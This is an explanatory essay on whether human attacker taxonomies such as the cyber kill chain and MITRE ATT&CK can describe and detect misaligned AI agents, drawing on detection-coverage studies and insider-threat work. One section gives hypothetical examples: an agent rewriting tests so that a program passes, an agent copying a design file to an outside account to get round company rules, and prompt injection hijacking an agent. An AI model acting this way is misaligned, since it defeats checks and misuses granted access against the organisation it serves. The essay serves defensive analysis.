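# Do taxonomies of human attacker behaviour fit the threat from misaligned AI agents?

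## What are attacker taxonomies, and what is a misaligned agent?

An attacker taxonomy is a shared list of the things intruders do when they break into computer systems. Security teams use these lists to describe break-ins in common terms and to choose which warning signs to watch for. Two are very widely used. The cyber kill chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, divides an intrusion into seven successive phases. ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains, lists hundreds of attacker behaviours.

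Both taxonomies grew out of the study of human intruders, most of whom started outside the organisation they attacked. Organisations now also give AI agents accounts, tools and work, so an agent that pursued the wrong goals would start from inside. Whether the taxonomies would help anyone notice such an agent depends on what they contain and on what counts as a misaligned agent.

### The kill chain

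By the late 2000s Lockheed Martin's incident responders faced what the industry calls advanced persistent threats: well-funded groups that go after the same kinds of secrets for years. Antivirus software and prompt patching did not stop them, because they could bring custom malware and use flaws that no vendor knew about. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, argued that defenders were looking at too small a piece of the problem. The flaw is one step in a longer process, and the process has seven phases:

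1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package travels to the target. Email attachments, websites and USB sticks were the commonest routes that Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
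5. Installation: the code plants a backdoor, so that the intruder can stay.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server outside, and the intruder gets hands-on control.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, which is usually to copy data out.

The phases form a chain because an intruder has to get through each one to reach the last, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". This reverses the common complaint among security people that an attacker has to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. The order of the phases also helps investigators. A team that catches a backdoor contacting the intruder's server can infer that delivery and exploitation have already worked, and go back to find out how.

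The paper's evidence is three emails sent to Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two, a day apart, carried PDFs that exploited the same known flaw and installed the same backdoor. The third came more than two weeks later from a new sender. Its subject was celebrities without makeup, whereas the earlier emails had been about aerospace and missile defence, and it exploited a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. But it came through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor, and the defenders stopped it.

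The demonstration is good but narrow, since it covers one company and one adversary who reused tools. Hutchins and colleagues also base their reasoning on the explicit premise that the intruder must "develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary". If someone can reach the objective without going through a phase, a defence at that phase won't stop them.

### ATT&CK

The kill chain is too coarse for an analyst to use it to decide which log to open, because a stage such as "actions on objectives" could cover almost anything. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013, for an internal project on catching intruders who were already inside a Windows network, and released it in 2015 with 96 techniques. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe it as a middle level between life-cycle models such as the kill chain and databases of individual exploits and malware. They say it covers how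 "external adversaries" compromise networks and operate within them.

The catalogue sorts attacker behaviour into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal at one point in an intrusion, such as gaining credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as extracting stored passwords from the operating system, and many techniques have sub-techniques that name the method more exactly. A procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular occasion, including the tool they used. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the tactics, unlike the kill chain's phases, come in no fixed order, and that a single intrusion need not include them all.

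Since tactics are goals, assigning an action to a tactic means deciding why the attacker did it. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files. This counts as Defence Evasion if the intruder is covering their tracks and as Impact if they are trying to do damage, even if the command is identical.

Before adding a behaviour to ATT&CK, MITRE wants evidence that real attackers have used it. According to *Contribute*, MITRE's page for people proposing additions, ATT&CK excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams (hired or in-house testers who play the attacker) have used. MITRE used to be less strict. The 2020 revision of the design paper left room for published offensive research that no known adversary had yet adopted, and the FAQ still mentions such research as a source. Under either rule, behaviour that nobody has caught, or that victims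 have kept quiet about, tends to stay out, and Strom and colleagues reckon that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

The current release is version 20, dated 13 October 2026, which has had one minor revision. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise part, which covers office networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, alongside 178 named groups and 57 campaigns. Smaller catalogues cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The tactics change occasionally. In MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), the Defense Evasion tactic became two, Stealth and Defense Impairment.

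### One stolen file in both models

In a simple theft, an outsider gets a design file from an engineering firm by emailing the firm a malicious PDF, much as the 2009 intruders tried to do.

| What happens | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider finds an engineer's email address | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Identity Information |
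| The outsider builds the PDF | Weaponization | Resource Development | Develop Capabilities |
| The email arrives | Delivery | Initial Access | Phishing |
| The engineer opens the PDF and the code runs | Exploitation | Execution | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| The code sets a backdoor to restart on a schedule | Installation | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job |
| The backdoor takes orders over ordinary web traffic | Command and control | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol |
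| The intruder looks up the machine's network settings | Actions on objectives | Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery |
| The intruder copies the design file | Actions on objectives | Collection | Data from Local System |
| The file leaves through the backdoor | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The kill chain and ATT&CK divide the break-in itself in almost the same way. Once the intruder controls a machine, the kill chain has a single phase, while ATT&CK has several tactics. MITRE originally included Collection in Exfiltration, but separated them because gathering data and sending it out are distinct actions that often happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to notice.

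### What defenders do with the taxonomies

In everyday work, analysts often use these taxonomies to write alerts. An analyst picks a technique, works out what trace it leaves in the logs, writes a rule that fires on that trace, and tags the rule with the technique's name. Together, the tags form a coverage map, a grid with a cell for each technique that is green if a rule exists and red if none does.

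Teams also use the catalogue to test their defences. *Defenses in Summary*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group with industry members, recommends a tool called ATT&CK Navigator for keeping the map. It also recommends libraries of small tests that imitate known attacker behaviours, which teams can use to check whether their defences react. Strom and colleagues suggest using the catalogue to compare security products before buying one.

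Taxonomies also help investigators compare incidents, because reports that use the same names for the same actions can be read side by side. They are much less useful for working out who was responsible. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that only 34 per cent of the threat groups in ATT&CK have any technique that no other group uses. Because most attackers do the same things, a list of techniques is weak evidence of who was behind an intrusion, and it is probably not much better evidence of whether the attacker was a person or a program.

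### Misaligned agents and trusted workflows

An AI agent is a generative model plus software that lets it use tools, for example to run commands, read files or send messages. NIST, the US government's standards agency, gives roughly this definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A misaligned agent uses its tools to pursue ends its developer or operator did not intend. Calling these "ends" doesn't require a theory of machine minds. An agent told to make a program pass its tests is misaligned if it keeps rewriting the tests instead of the program, because its actions serve a result that nobody wanted.

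A trusted workflow is work for which an organisation has given an agent or employee the necessary access. For example, a coding agent may be given a key to the source code, permission to change it and an account on the test servers, so it does not have to break in.

Unreliability is a separate problem from misalignment. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to the NIST notice, points out that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes when it repeats a task, and that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". If an agent deletes the wrong folder, it may be hard to tell from the logs alone whether it was confused or pursuing a misaligned goal.

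People also use "AI attack" for several situations that have little in common, and the example of the stolen design file can illustrate them all. If the outsider gets a model to write the email, or to run most of the intrusion, this is a human attacker using AI. The goal is still the outsider's, and the attack still starts outside the firm. MITRE added a case of this kind to ATT&CK in version 20, a campaign on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

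Now suppose that the firm runs its own agent, with legitimate access to the design files, and the outsider plants instructions in a document that the agent will read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent uses the firm's access to send the file out, but a human has hijacked the agent with hostile instructions from outside. A model that someone has deliberately backdoored is a similar case, because it also serves a human's ends. MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on or through AI systems.

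The final case involves no outsider and no attack. The firm's agent copies the design file to an external account because, say, this lets it finish a job that the firm's rules were slowing down. The agent is pursuing its own misdirected ends within work that the firm gave it.

NIST makes much the same distinctions. Its notice sets aside the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, lists adversarial data and deliberate backdoors as risks, and puts uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives" in a separate category. Elsewhere NIST describes these as models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The notice is a request for information and reports no incidents, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show how often any of this happens.

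The taxonomies may not fit an agent that has no outsider behind it. The other cases all involve a human adversary, which the taxonomies are meant to describe.

### Three measures of fit

A taxonomy can fit a threat well in one sense and badly in another, so it helps to have separate measures.

Descriptive coverage is the share of an incident's harmful steps for which the taxonomy has an entry. The file theft above has nine steps and ATT&CK has an entry for each, so coverage is 100 per cent. If ATT&CK had entries for only six, coverage would be 67 per cent. A high score means that investigators can describe the incident in standard terms afterwards, even if nobody noticed it at the time.

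Detection coverage is the share of a taxonomy's entries for which a defender has a working alert. A team with working alerts for 150 of the 227 Enterprise techniques has 66 per cent coverage. But Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, notes that attackers can carry out a single technique, such as creating a scheduled task, in several different ways. If a technique has eight known variants, a team whose rules catch two can show the same green cell on its coverage map as a team whose rules catch all eight. The percentage of green cells is therefore closer to an upper limit on coverage than to a measurement of it. Strom and colleagues consider full coverage unrealistic and warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist.

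Discrimination is the ability to tell harmful uses of a technique from permitted ones. The intruder in the table looked up a machine's network settings with the same command that technicians use to diagnose a broken connection. If technicians run it a thousand times a month and the intruder runs it once, an alert on every use would catch the intruder but be wrong 1,000 times out of 1,001. The alert would be close to useless, even though the taxonomy has an entry for the step and the entry has an alert. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call this an ambiguous technique, one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent".

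The usual remedy is to look at the context. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) advise defenders to check who ran the command and with what privileges, what exactly ran, when and on which machine, and which other techniques appeared around the same time. A network lookup looks suspicious if it happens at three in the morning, from an account that never runs them, just before a bulk copy from a file server. They write that "detection engineers need to infer motive from security logs". Much of that inference relies on comparing activity with what is normal for the account, so it works best on someone whose activity is unusual for that account.

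## How much of a real intrusion do the taxonomies describe?

Nobody seems to have taken a large sample of intrusions and counted the steps that have no ATT&CK entry, which would be the obvious way to measure ATT&CK's coverage. But there is decent evidence on where the kill chain fails to describe intrusions, and good data on which ATT&CK techniques investigators encounter.

### What the seven phases left out

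Paul Pols's 2017 master's thesis tested kill chain models against simulated attacks and against real ones by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of reading notes on Pols's model, records two criticisms of Lockheed Martin's version. The first is that Lockheed Martin's model focuses on malware and the organisation's perimeter, so it leaves out what an intruder does once inside. The second is that attackers can bypass some of its phases.

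Skipped phases are the bigger problem for a model that relies on blocking one phase to stop an attack. An intruder who logs in with a working password may have no malicious package to deliver and no flaw to exploit. Pols advised defenders to worry less about stopping every attack as early as possible and to put defences at the phases that occur most often.

Pols also proposed a replacement, the Unified Kill Chain, which merges Lockheed Martin's phases with ATT&CK's tactics. According to Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain*, it has three main stages: Initial Foothold, Network Propagation and Action on Objectives. Network Propagation addresses the largest omission in Lockheed Martin's seven phases, which have no separate phase for spreading from one machine to the next. Pols added social engineering (tricking people) and pivoting (using a compromised machine to reach others that the intruder couldn't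 reach directly). He also criticised ATT&CK, whose tactics don't include information about time.

A few cases are enough to prove that intruders can skip a phase, but not to show how often they do. Data on frequency has to come from companies that investigate break-ins.

### Which techniques investigators find

The best recent figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business. It covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. These were the ten commonest techniques:

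| ATT&CK technique | In plain words | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | Running commands or scripts | 45.9% |
| Data Staged | Gathering data in one place before taking it | 39.6% |
| File and Directory Discovery | Looking through files and folders | 33.5% |
| Remote Services | Logging in to one machine from another | 30.6% |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | Attacking a flaw in an internet-facing server | 27.7% |
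| Obfuscated Files or Information | Disguising code or data | 27.2% |
| Indicator Removal | Deleting traces | 24.8% |
| Ingress Tool Transfer | Bringing in tools from outside | 24.5% |
| System Owner/User Discovery | Checking who uses a machine | 24.0% |
| External Remote Services | Getting in through remote-access systems | 23.8% |

Administrators also use several of these techniques in their normal work. Mandiant gives this overlap as one reason the top entry is popular, since its commands come with the system and an intruder who uses them is less likely to set off an alarm.

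An appendix lists every technique that Mandiant, a major response firm, recorded in a year of investigations, about 150. ATT&CK now has 227, so roughly a third of its techniques never came up. The fraction is approximate because Mandiant used version 18. Only 44 techniques appeared in at least a tenth of investigations, while 25 each appeared in 0.2 per cent, which probably means one case. The percentages add up to an average of about ten techniques per investigation, with the 44 common techniques accounting for three-quarters of the total.

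*Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, by the security research firm Cyentia, supports this. It compared 22 industry sources and found that 36 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in none of them. It is a little odd that one firm's appendix covers as much of the catalogue as 22 sources combined. Perhaps many of those sources publish only the techniques they see most.

The largest dataset comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which collects "sightings", security events that a contributor has labelled with an ATT&CK technique. To find out how many techniques an average organisation needs to defend against, the Center analysed over a million events from a 26-month period, supplied by contributors such as Fortinet, Verizon and JP Morgan Chase. Security software generated most of the events and no person checked them, so a badly tuned rule that fires repeatedly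 could make a rare technique look common. Mandiant has far fewer cases, but people investigated each of them.

Even a professional investigation can leave parts of an intrusion unrecorded. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 per cent of its 2025 cases, but the exfiltration techniques in the appendix add up to less than 15 per cent of cases, even if each case involved only one. So in about a quarter of all investigations, Mandiant found evidence of theft but recorded no technique for how the data left. ATT&CK has entries for the usual routes, so a lack of suitable entries probably doesn't explain the gap. The logs may have been missing, or the analysts may not have labelled that step.

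These data show that ATT&CK has plenty of entries for what investigators commonly find, and that most of these common findings fall under a few dozen headings. They don't directly measure how much of an intrusion ATT&CK describes, because Mandiant reports its findings in ATT&CK's terms, and a step with no ATT&CK entry would have no row in the appendix.

### From written guidance to working alerts

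Detection coverage is easier to study, because vendors publish their rules and ATT&CK includes advice on how to spot techniques. The advice is fairly complete. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, extracted the techniques that ATT&CK associates with 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare organisations. The resulting 1,214 records covered 333 techniques and sub-techniques. ATT&CK had detection guidance for 294 of the 333, or 88.3 per cent.

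Someone still has to turn written guidance into a detection rule, though. Rahi and colleagues picked 42 techniques that they thought healthcare defenders should deal with first, based on how many attackers used them, how little ATT&CK offered on detecting them, and whether ransomware groups exploited related flaws. They found ready-made rules for only 12 of these techniques in Sigma, a free crowdsourced collection.

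The guidance is thinnest for the earliest steps of an attack. The version of ATT&CK that Rahi and colleagues used lists data sources for each technique, which are the kinds of record in which a defender might see it. Reconnaissance techniques average 0.67 data sources and those for resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure) average 1.59, while exfiltration techniques average 5.0. The most common tactic in their data is Defense Evasion, at 15 to 20 per cent of recorded technique use each year, and its techniques average 3.69 data sources, which they class as adequate. Their numbers therefore don't really support their claim that guidance is weakest at the stages where attackers concentrate their effort.

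Another possible explanation for the thin guidance is that much of an intruder's early work happens outside the victim's network. When an intruder collects email addresses from a conference website, the target's own systems record nothing, and advice from MITRE would not change that.

What commercial products detect is a better guide to what defenders can expect. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) collected the October 2022 detection rules of three widely used products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. These products monitor activity on computers, and nearly all their rules carry ATT&CK tags. Of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK, Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55 per cent, Splunk for 52 per cent and Elastic for 48 per cent.

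Many of those rules are weak. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines how much damage the attack could do with how likely the alert is to be right. If only high-risk rules count, coverage falls to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic. Busy analysts look at high-risk alerts first, so these figures are probably closer to what a security team would act on.

Buying more products increases coverage, but all three together covered only 138 techniques, or 72 per cent, and left 53 with no rule. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of the 53 to work out why. They judged that none of the suggested detection methods was effective for 21 of them, and MITRE's own text warns of the difficulty for 14 of those. One example is malware that checks whether it is on the intended victim's machine before acting. Plenty of innocent software also looks up details of the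 machine it runs on, so a rule for this would produce many false alarms.

The products could not cover some other techniques. Thirteen of these target systems other than the computers that the products monitor, and eight take place on other people's platforms, such as social media. Nine depend on which applications the customer runs, so a vendor can't write one rule that works for every customer. Coverage was also low for the early steps of an intrusion. The three products together had rules for 4 of 10 reconnaissance techniques and 2 of 7 resource development techniques, compared with 12 of 13 for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater rights on a system.

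Virkud and colleagues also examined Sigma, and found rules for 79 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques. Rahi and colleagues report rules for only 29 per cent of their 42 priority techniques, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, particularly since the 42 include some of the best-known attacker behaviours. They counted sub-techniques separately, which would lower their figure, but it still looks too low. They also give the number of attackers using the Windows command shell as 11 in their text and 17 in their table. The 88.3 per cent is a simple count of entries with guidance, so it deserves more trust than their rankings.

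The number of rules behind a green cell varies widely. In the three commercial products, 10 to 13 per cent of techniques have exactly one rule, while Carbon Black has 142 rules for a single technique, in which an intruder gets a trusted system program to run malicious code. Some entries are also very broad. Rahi and colleagues matched 679 exploited vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques, and most fell under one entry, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

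### One test, three scores

Since 2018, MITRE has tested security products by imitating known attack groups, step by step, on machines where vendors have installed their software. The results show how much a coverage figure depends on what is counted. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first four rounds, up to 2022. After the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, the vendor CrowdStrike advertised 100 per cent detection across all 20 steps of the attack.

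The 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. By Shen and colleagues' count, CrowdStrike's product did not record 22 of them. It recorded the other 152 but raised an alarm for only 64, because a product can record an event without recognising it as malicious. The product therefore scored 100 per cent by steps, 87 per cent by substeps recorded, and 37 per cent by substeps that raised an alarm. Shen and colleagues found similar discrepancies in other vendors' claims.

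Results from different rounds are hard to compare because MITRE changed its categories and its way of counting between them. It changed the method again for the 2024 round, which Palo Alto Networks, a vendor that has taken part in the tests, described as the most challenging so far. MITRE builds the attack in every round from ATT&CK techniques, so a good score does not show how a product would handle behaviour outside the catalogue.

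### The same behaviour under different names

All these figures depend on two analysts giving the same action the same label. To check this, Virkud and colleagues compared the labels for specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that at least two of the three products had rules for. They found 37 such threats. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique, and only one threat had identical labels throughout. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5 per cent. For FIN7, Splunk had tagged nine techniques, Elastic three and Carbon Black two, with no overlap.

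That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a group like FIN7 does many different things and the vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. Individual rules are clearer evidence. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of a standard tool that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic files its rule under Command and Control and Splunk uses Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would conclude that an intruder was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk would conclude that data was leaving it. Both labels are defensible, since an intruder can use such lookups for either purpose.

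When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that the variety in labels might even be a good thing. This is reasonable for an experienced analyst working through a single incident, because the label is only a starting point and the details of the alert matter more. Inconsistent labels are a bigger problem for statistics. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls labelling events "an art form" and gives the example of an intruder who uses a legitimate account to run a program through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. One analyst may record PowerShell and another Valid Accounts. The Center suggests recording both, but any ranking of techniques will depend partly on how its contributors label events.

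Loose labels also make high descriptive coverage easier to achieve. With 227 techniques whose definitions overlap, an analyst can nearly always find one that more or less fits. The incident then counts as described, even if a colleague would have chosen a different technique.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

A deeper problem is that every figure so far comes from detected intrusions. A method that nobody has noticed, investigated and reported has no ATT&CK entry, and the figures don't count it as a gap either.

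ATT&CK's measured coverage depends only on detected intrusions, however many others go undetected. Suppose that intruders break into ten companies and seven of the companies find out. If ATT&CK has an entry for every step in those seven cases, its measured coverage is 100 per cent, even if the intruders in the other three used techniques that appear in no catalogue.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes its data as "events that were found, not necessarily all attacks that occurred". It warns that a technique may become more common in the data because defenders have got better at detecting it, and says it can analyse only what contributors choose to send.

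This bias can reinforce itself. Security products generate most of the Center's events by applying rules. If no product has a rule for a technique, the technique produces few sightings and looks rare, so vendors have little reason to write a rule for it. The 36 per cent of techniques that Cyentia found in no industry source probably include some that attackers rarely use and some that defenders rarely detect, and counting sightings can't distinguish between them.

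The healthcare study shows how publication can distort a trend. Rahi and colleagues report that between 2017 and 2024 initial access fell from 9.0 per cent of recorded technique use to zero, and persistence (keeping a way back in) from 11.2 per cent to zero. But intruders still had to enter the networks they attacked, and Mandiant's investigators found them exploiting internet-facing servers in more than a quarter of their 2025 cases. Rahi and colleagues assigned each technique to the year in which MITRE created the page for the first associated attacker, and they acknowledge that this tracks documentation rather than use. They suggest that techniques which leave less evidence also generate fewer reports. That could explain part of the fall, but the dating method seems a likelier cause.

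Mandiant's figures on how victims learn of intrusions suggest what might be missing. In 2025, 52 per cent of the organisations detected the intrusion themselves, 34 per cent were told by outsiders such as the police or a security company, and 14 per cent heard from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. Unlike an extortionist, who has to make contact to get paid, a spy has no reason to alert the victim. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery. For espionage the median was 122 days, and that includes only the cases that were eventually discovered.

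Mandiant's data is also biased in the other direction, because a company that catches an intruder in the first hour has less need to hire Mandiant. Quick successes are probably under-represented, so defenders may be doing better against ordinary attacks than the 52 per cent suggests. That doesn't mean they are doing better against unlisted methods, since a quick success usually means that the intruder's actions matched an existing detection rule.

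MITRE says ATT&CK was never meant to be complete. Its staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception they meet is that the catalogue summarises every attack technique. They said it may lack what advanced attackers have recently started to do, because entries must be based on verified behaviour. This is a fair defence, since if MITRE admitted every attack somebody could imagine, the list would be much longer and defenders could not tell which entries mattered.

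This is a weaker defence of how people use ATT&CK. Virkud and colleagues counted at least 19 vendors that had used ATT&CK in their advertising, and cite a 2020 survey in which 57 per cent of security professionals said they used it to judge the products they had deployed. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure".

### What a coverage percentage is worth

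The share of catalogued techniques a team has alerts for can be a poor guide to how much real attacker activity it is watching for. The 44 most common techniques make up about 19 per cent of the current catalogue but three-quarters of the technique sightings in Mandiant's investigations. Most defenders would be better off with good alerts for only those 44 than with alerts for all the other techniques, even though the latter would cover about 81 per cent of the catalogue.

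Modest coverage can also be more useful than it sounds. If an average intrusion involves ten recorded techniques, a defender has ten chances to notice it. Suppose that each technique had a 25 per cent chance of setting off a useful alert, independently of the others. Only about 6 per cent of such intrusions would set off none. The kill chain's central good idea is that an intrusion gives defenders several chances to catch it, and that remains true without the seven phases.

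Detection rules don't always fail independently, because an intruder can avoid dozens of them at once by choosing where to work, however many techniques the coverage map marks as covered. UNC5221, an espionage group with links to China, works from network appliances that can't run endpoint detection software. Mandiant describes it stealing credentials there, moving on to backup and virtualisation systems, and staying for a long time while avoiding actions likely to raise an alarm.

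A team can still reasonably use a coverage percentage to find gaps in its detection rules. If it has no rule for remote logins, which appeared in three in ten Mandiant investigations, it should probably write one soon. But to estimate its chance of catching the next intruder from that percentage, the team would need to know how often its alerts fire in real attacks and how many attacks it never sees. *SoK*, a review of the research on ATT&CK by Roy, Panaousis and colleagues (2023), found few studies of how well the catalogue supports intrusion detection in real settings, and little work on adapting it to detect new threats.

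## Which human attackers do the taxonomies describe badly?

### Intruders who log in

In the stolen-file example, the outsider had to trick an engineer into running malicious code. An intruder who already has the engineer's password can log in. They can then do much of what they want with software that the firm's own administrators use, such as command shells and remote desktops. Security people call this use of existing tools "living off the land".

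ATT&CK covers all of this behaviour, listing logins with a real account under Valid Accounts and including entries for the usual built-in tools. But the same entries also describe an administrator's ordinary work, so they are poor at distinguishing these intrusions from legitimate activity.

Published estimates of how common they are range from 9 per cent to almost 90 per cent, mostly because investigators count different things. The largest collection of cases is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company that this year covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among breaches where Verizon knew how the attackers got in, excluding accidents and misuse by staff, 13 per cent involved abused credentials and 31 per cent involved an exploited software flaw. Credential abuse used to be the most common way in. The news site Security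 Point Break (2026) points out that part of the fall is because Verizon now counts pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) separately.

Among their 2025 cases with a known entry route, Mandiant's investigators traced a lower share, 9 per cent, to stolen credentials, down from 16 per cent the year before. In cases involving cloud services, the share was 16 per cent.

These numbers understate how many intruders log in, because Mandiant sorts cases by how the intruder obtained access. One criminal group phoned company help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for password resets. Mandiant counts that as voice phishing, which accounted for 11 per cent of cases overall and 23 per cent in the cloud. Malicious insiders, who already have accounts, made up another 6 per cent overall and 14 per cent in the cloud. Adding these two groups to the intruders already counted as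 logging in brings the total to about a quarter of Mandiant's cases and just over half of its cloud cases. This is a rough estimate, since some phone calls end with the victim installing something instead of giving up a password.

The figure near 90 per cent comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which found that identity weaknesses "played a material role" in that share of the company's investigations. This is a much looser test than asking how the intruder got in, since an account with excess permissions could presumably count. Palo Alto Networks sells identity protection products, so it has a reason to prefer the looser test.

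Intruders often don't need to exploit a flaw after they get in, either. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), reports that 83 per cent of the privilege escalation incidents in Verizon's data involved no software vulnerability. Mandiant found intruders using the Windows command shell in 26 per cent of its investigations, the scripting tool PowerShell in 24 per cent and Remote Desktop in 22 per cent. One of the best-known hacking tools, a backdoor called BEACON from the commercial kit Cobalt Strike, fell from 28 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2021 to 2 per cent in 2025. Intruders still use malware, though, and Mandiant came across 224 families of it in 2025, slightly more than the year before.

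In 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6395 broke into a software provider and stole the digital tokens that let the provider connect to its clients' systems. It used the tokens to enter those systems, download source code and search the code for more keys. An analyst could describe each of these steps in ATT&CK's terms, but at the time, a client's logs would have shown a connection that the client had approved, using a token that was still valid.

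Cyentia found Valid Accounts under four different tactics, since a working account can get an intruder in, keep them in, give them more rights or help them blend in. Even when the label is correct, an analyst can't tell from the label alone which of these the intruder used the account for.

Context is the remedy, as it is for other ambiguous techniques. Feffer and colleagues describe two ways of combining weak signals. In direct correlation, the defender looks for a chain of actions in which each depends on the one before, which suits a search for a particular known attacker or tool. In loose correlation, the defender checks only whether several mildly suspicious techniques involve the same machine or user, in any order. They found that the drawbacks of requiring a strict order often outweigh the benefits.

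Comparing an account's activity with its owner's usual habits has a reasonable chance of catching a thief with a stolen password, who probably doesn't know those habits. An insider is harder to catch because they are using their own account, and its usual activity is theirs.

### Insiders in ATT&CK's terms

An insider is a person who does harm with access that the organisation granted. Insiders cause a small share of known breaches. Verizon classes 3 per cent of this year's breaches as privilege misuse, where people abuse the rights they have, down from 7 per cent a year earlier. The number of cases may not have fallen, because Verizon's collection of breaches is its largest yet.

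The main public attempt to describe insiders with ATT&CK is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures). It is meant to record the "technical mechanisms" that insiders use on IT systems. Organisations submit cases through a secure portal, and the Center's researchers check them. The *Knowledge Base* page describes each case as a sequence of ATT&CK techniques, together with the log sources that revealed them and facts about the suspect, such as whether they were an administrator, worked remotely or were on a performance improvement plan, and how long they had been in the job.

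The Center for Threat-Informed Defense began with 31 techniques and 20 sub-techniques in 2022. *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders* (Sundar, 2024) gives the totals after a March 2024 expansion as 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques, but these totals include repeats. The full list in the Center's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats* has 47 technique rows, but Valid Accounts takes up three of them and two other techniques take up two each. That leaves 43 distinct techniques, about 19 per cent of the 227 now in ATT&CK.

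The 43 techniques on the list are spread unevenly across tactics. ATT&CK puts some techniques under several tactics, so the table below counts each one once, under the tactic that seems to fit best. The table keeps Defense Evasion as a single tactic, as it was when the Center drew up the list.

| Tactic | Insider techniques |
|---|---|
| Collection | 8 |
| Impact | 6 |
| Exfiltration | 4 |
| Persistence | 4 |
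| Defense Evasion | 4 |
| Resource Development | 3 |
| Discovery | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 2 |
| Initial Access | 2 |
| Credential Access | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | 2 |
| Execution | 1 |
| Privilege Escalation | 1 |
| Command and Control | 1 |

Collection, exfiltration and impact account for 18 of the 43 techniques. Execution, privilege escalation and command and control hardly appear, which makes sense because an employee can usually do harm without bringing in code or gaining extra rights, and someone at the keyboard doesn't need to control the machine from a remote server. These are counts of techniques, though, so a tactic with only one technique could still appear in many cases.

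Five of Mandiant's ten most common techniques are also on the insider list: gathering data in one place, logging in to one machine from another, disguising files, deleting traces and using remote-access systems. The other five are missing. Some of these absences are expected, since insiders have little reason to attack an internet-facing server or bring in tools from outside. But File and Directory Discovery is also missing, although at least one insider in these cases almost certainly looked through folders. Probably nobody recorded it as a step in an attack, because employees look through folders every day.

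All the techniques on the insider list are also in ATT&CK. This is weak evidence that ATT&CK covers insiders well because, as with Mandiant's appendix, the way the cases are recorded more or less guarantees the overlap. If an employee talked a colleague into approving a payment, or quietly stopped doing a safety check, the organisation submitting the case would have to leave that out or put it in the notes.

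### What a log of techniques leaves out

Another part of MITRE, the Insider Threat Framework Initiative, is much more critical of using ATT&CK for insiders. It is building a separate framework from confidential case files and states that "threat frameworks for external adversaries do not work for insider threat". Its researchers argue that malicious insiders know how to use their organisation's own processes, hide their actions inside legitimate work, and take steps that break no rule or involve no computer. They also criticise existing frameworks for concentrating on computer activity and leaving out psychological and social signs.

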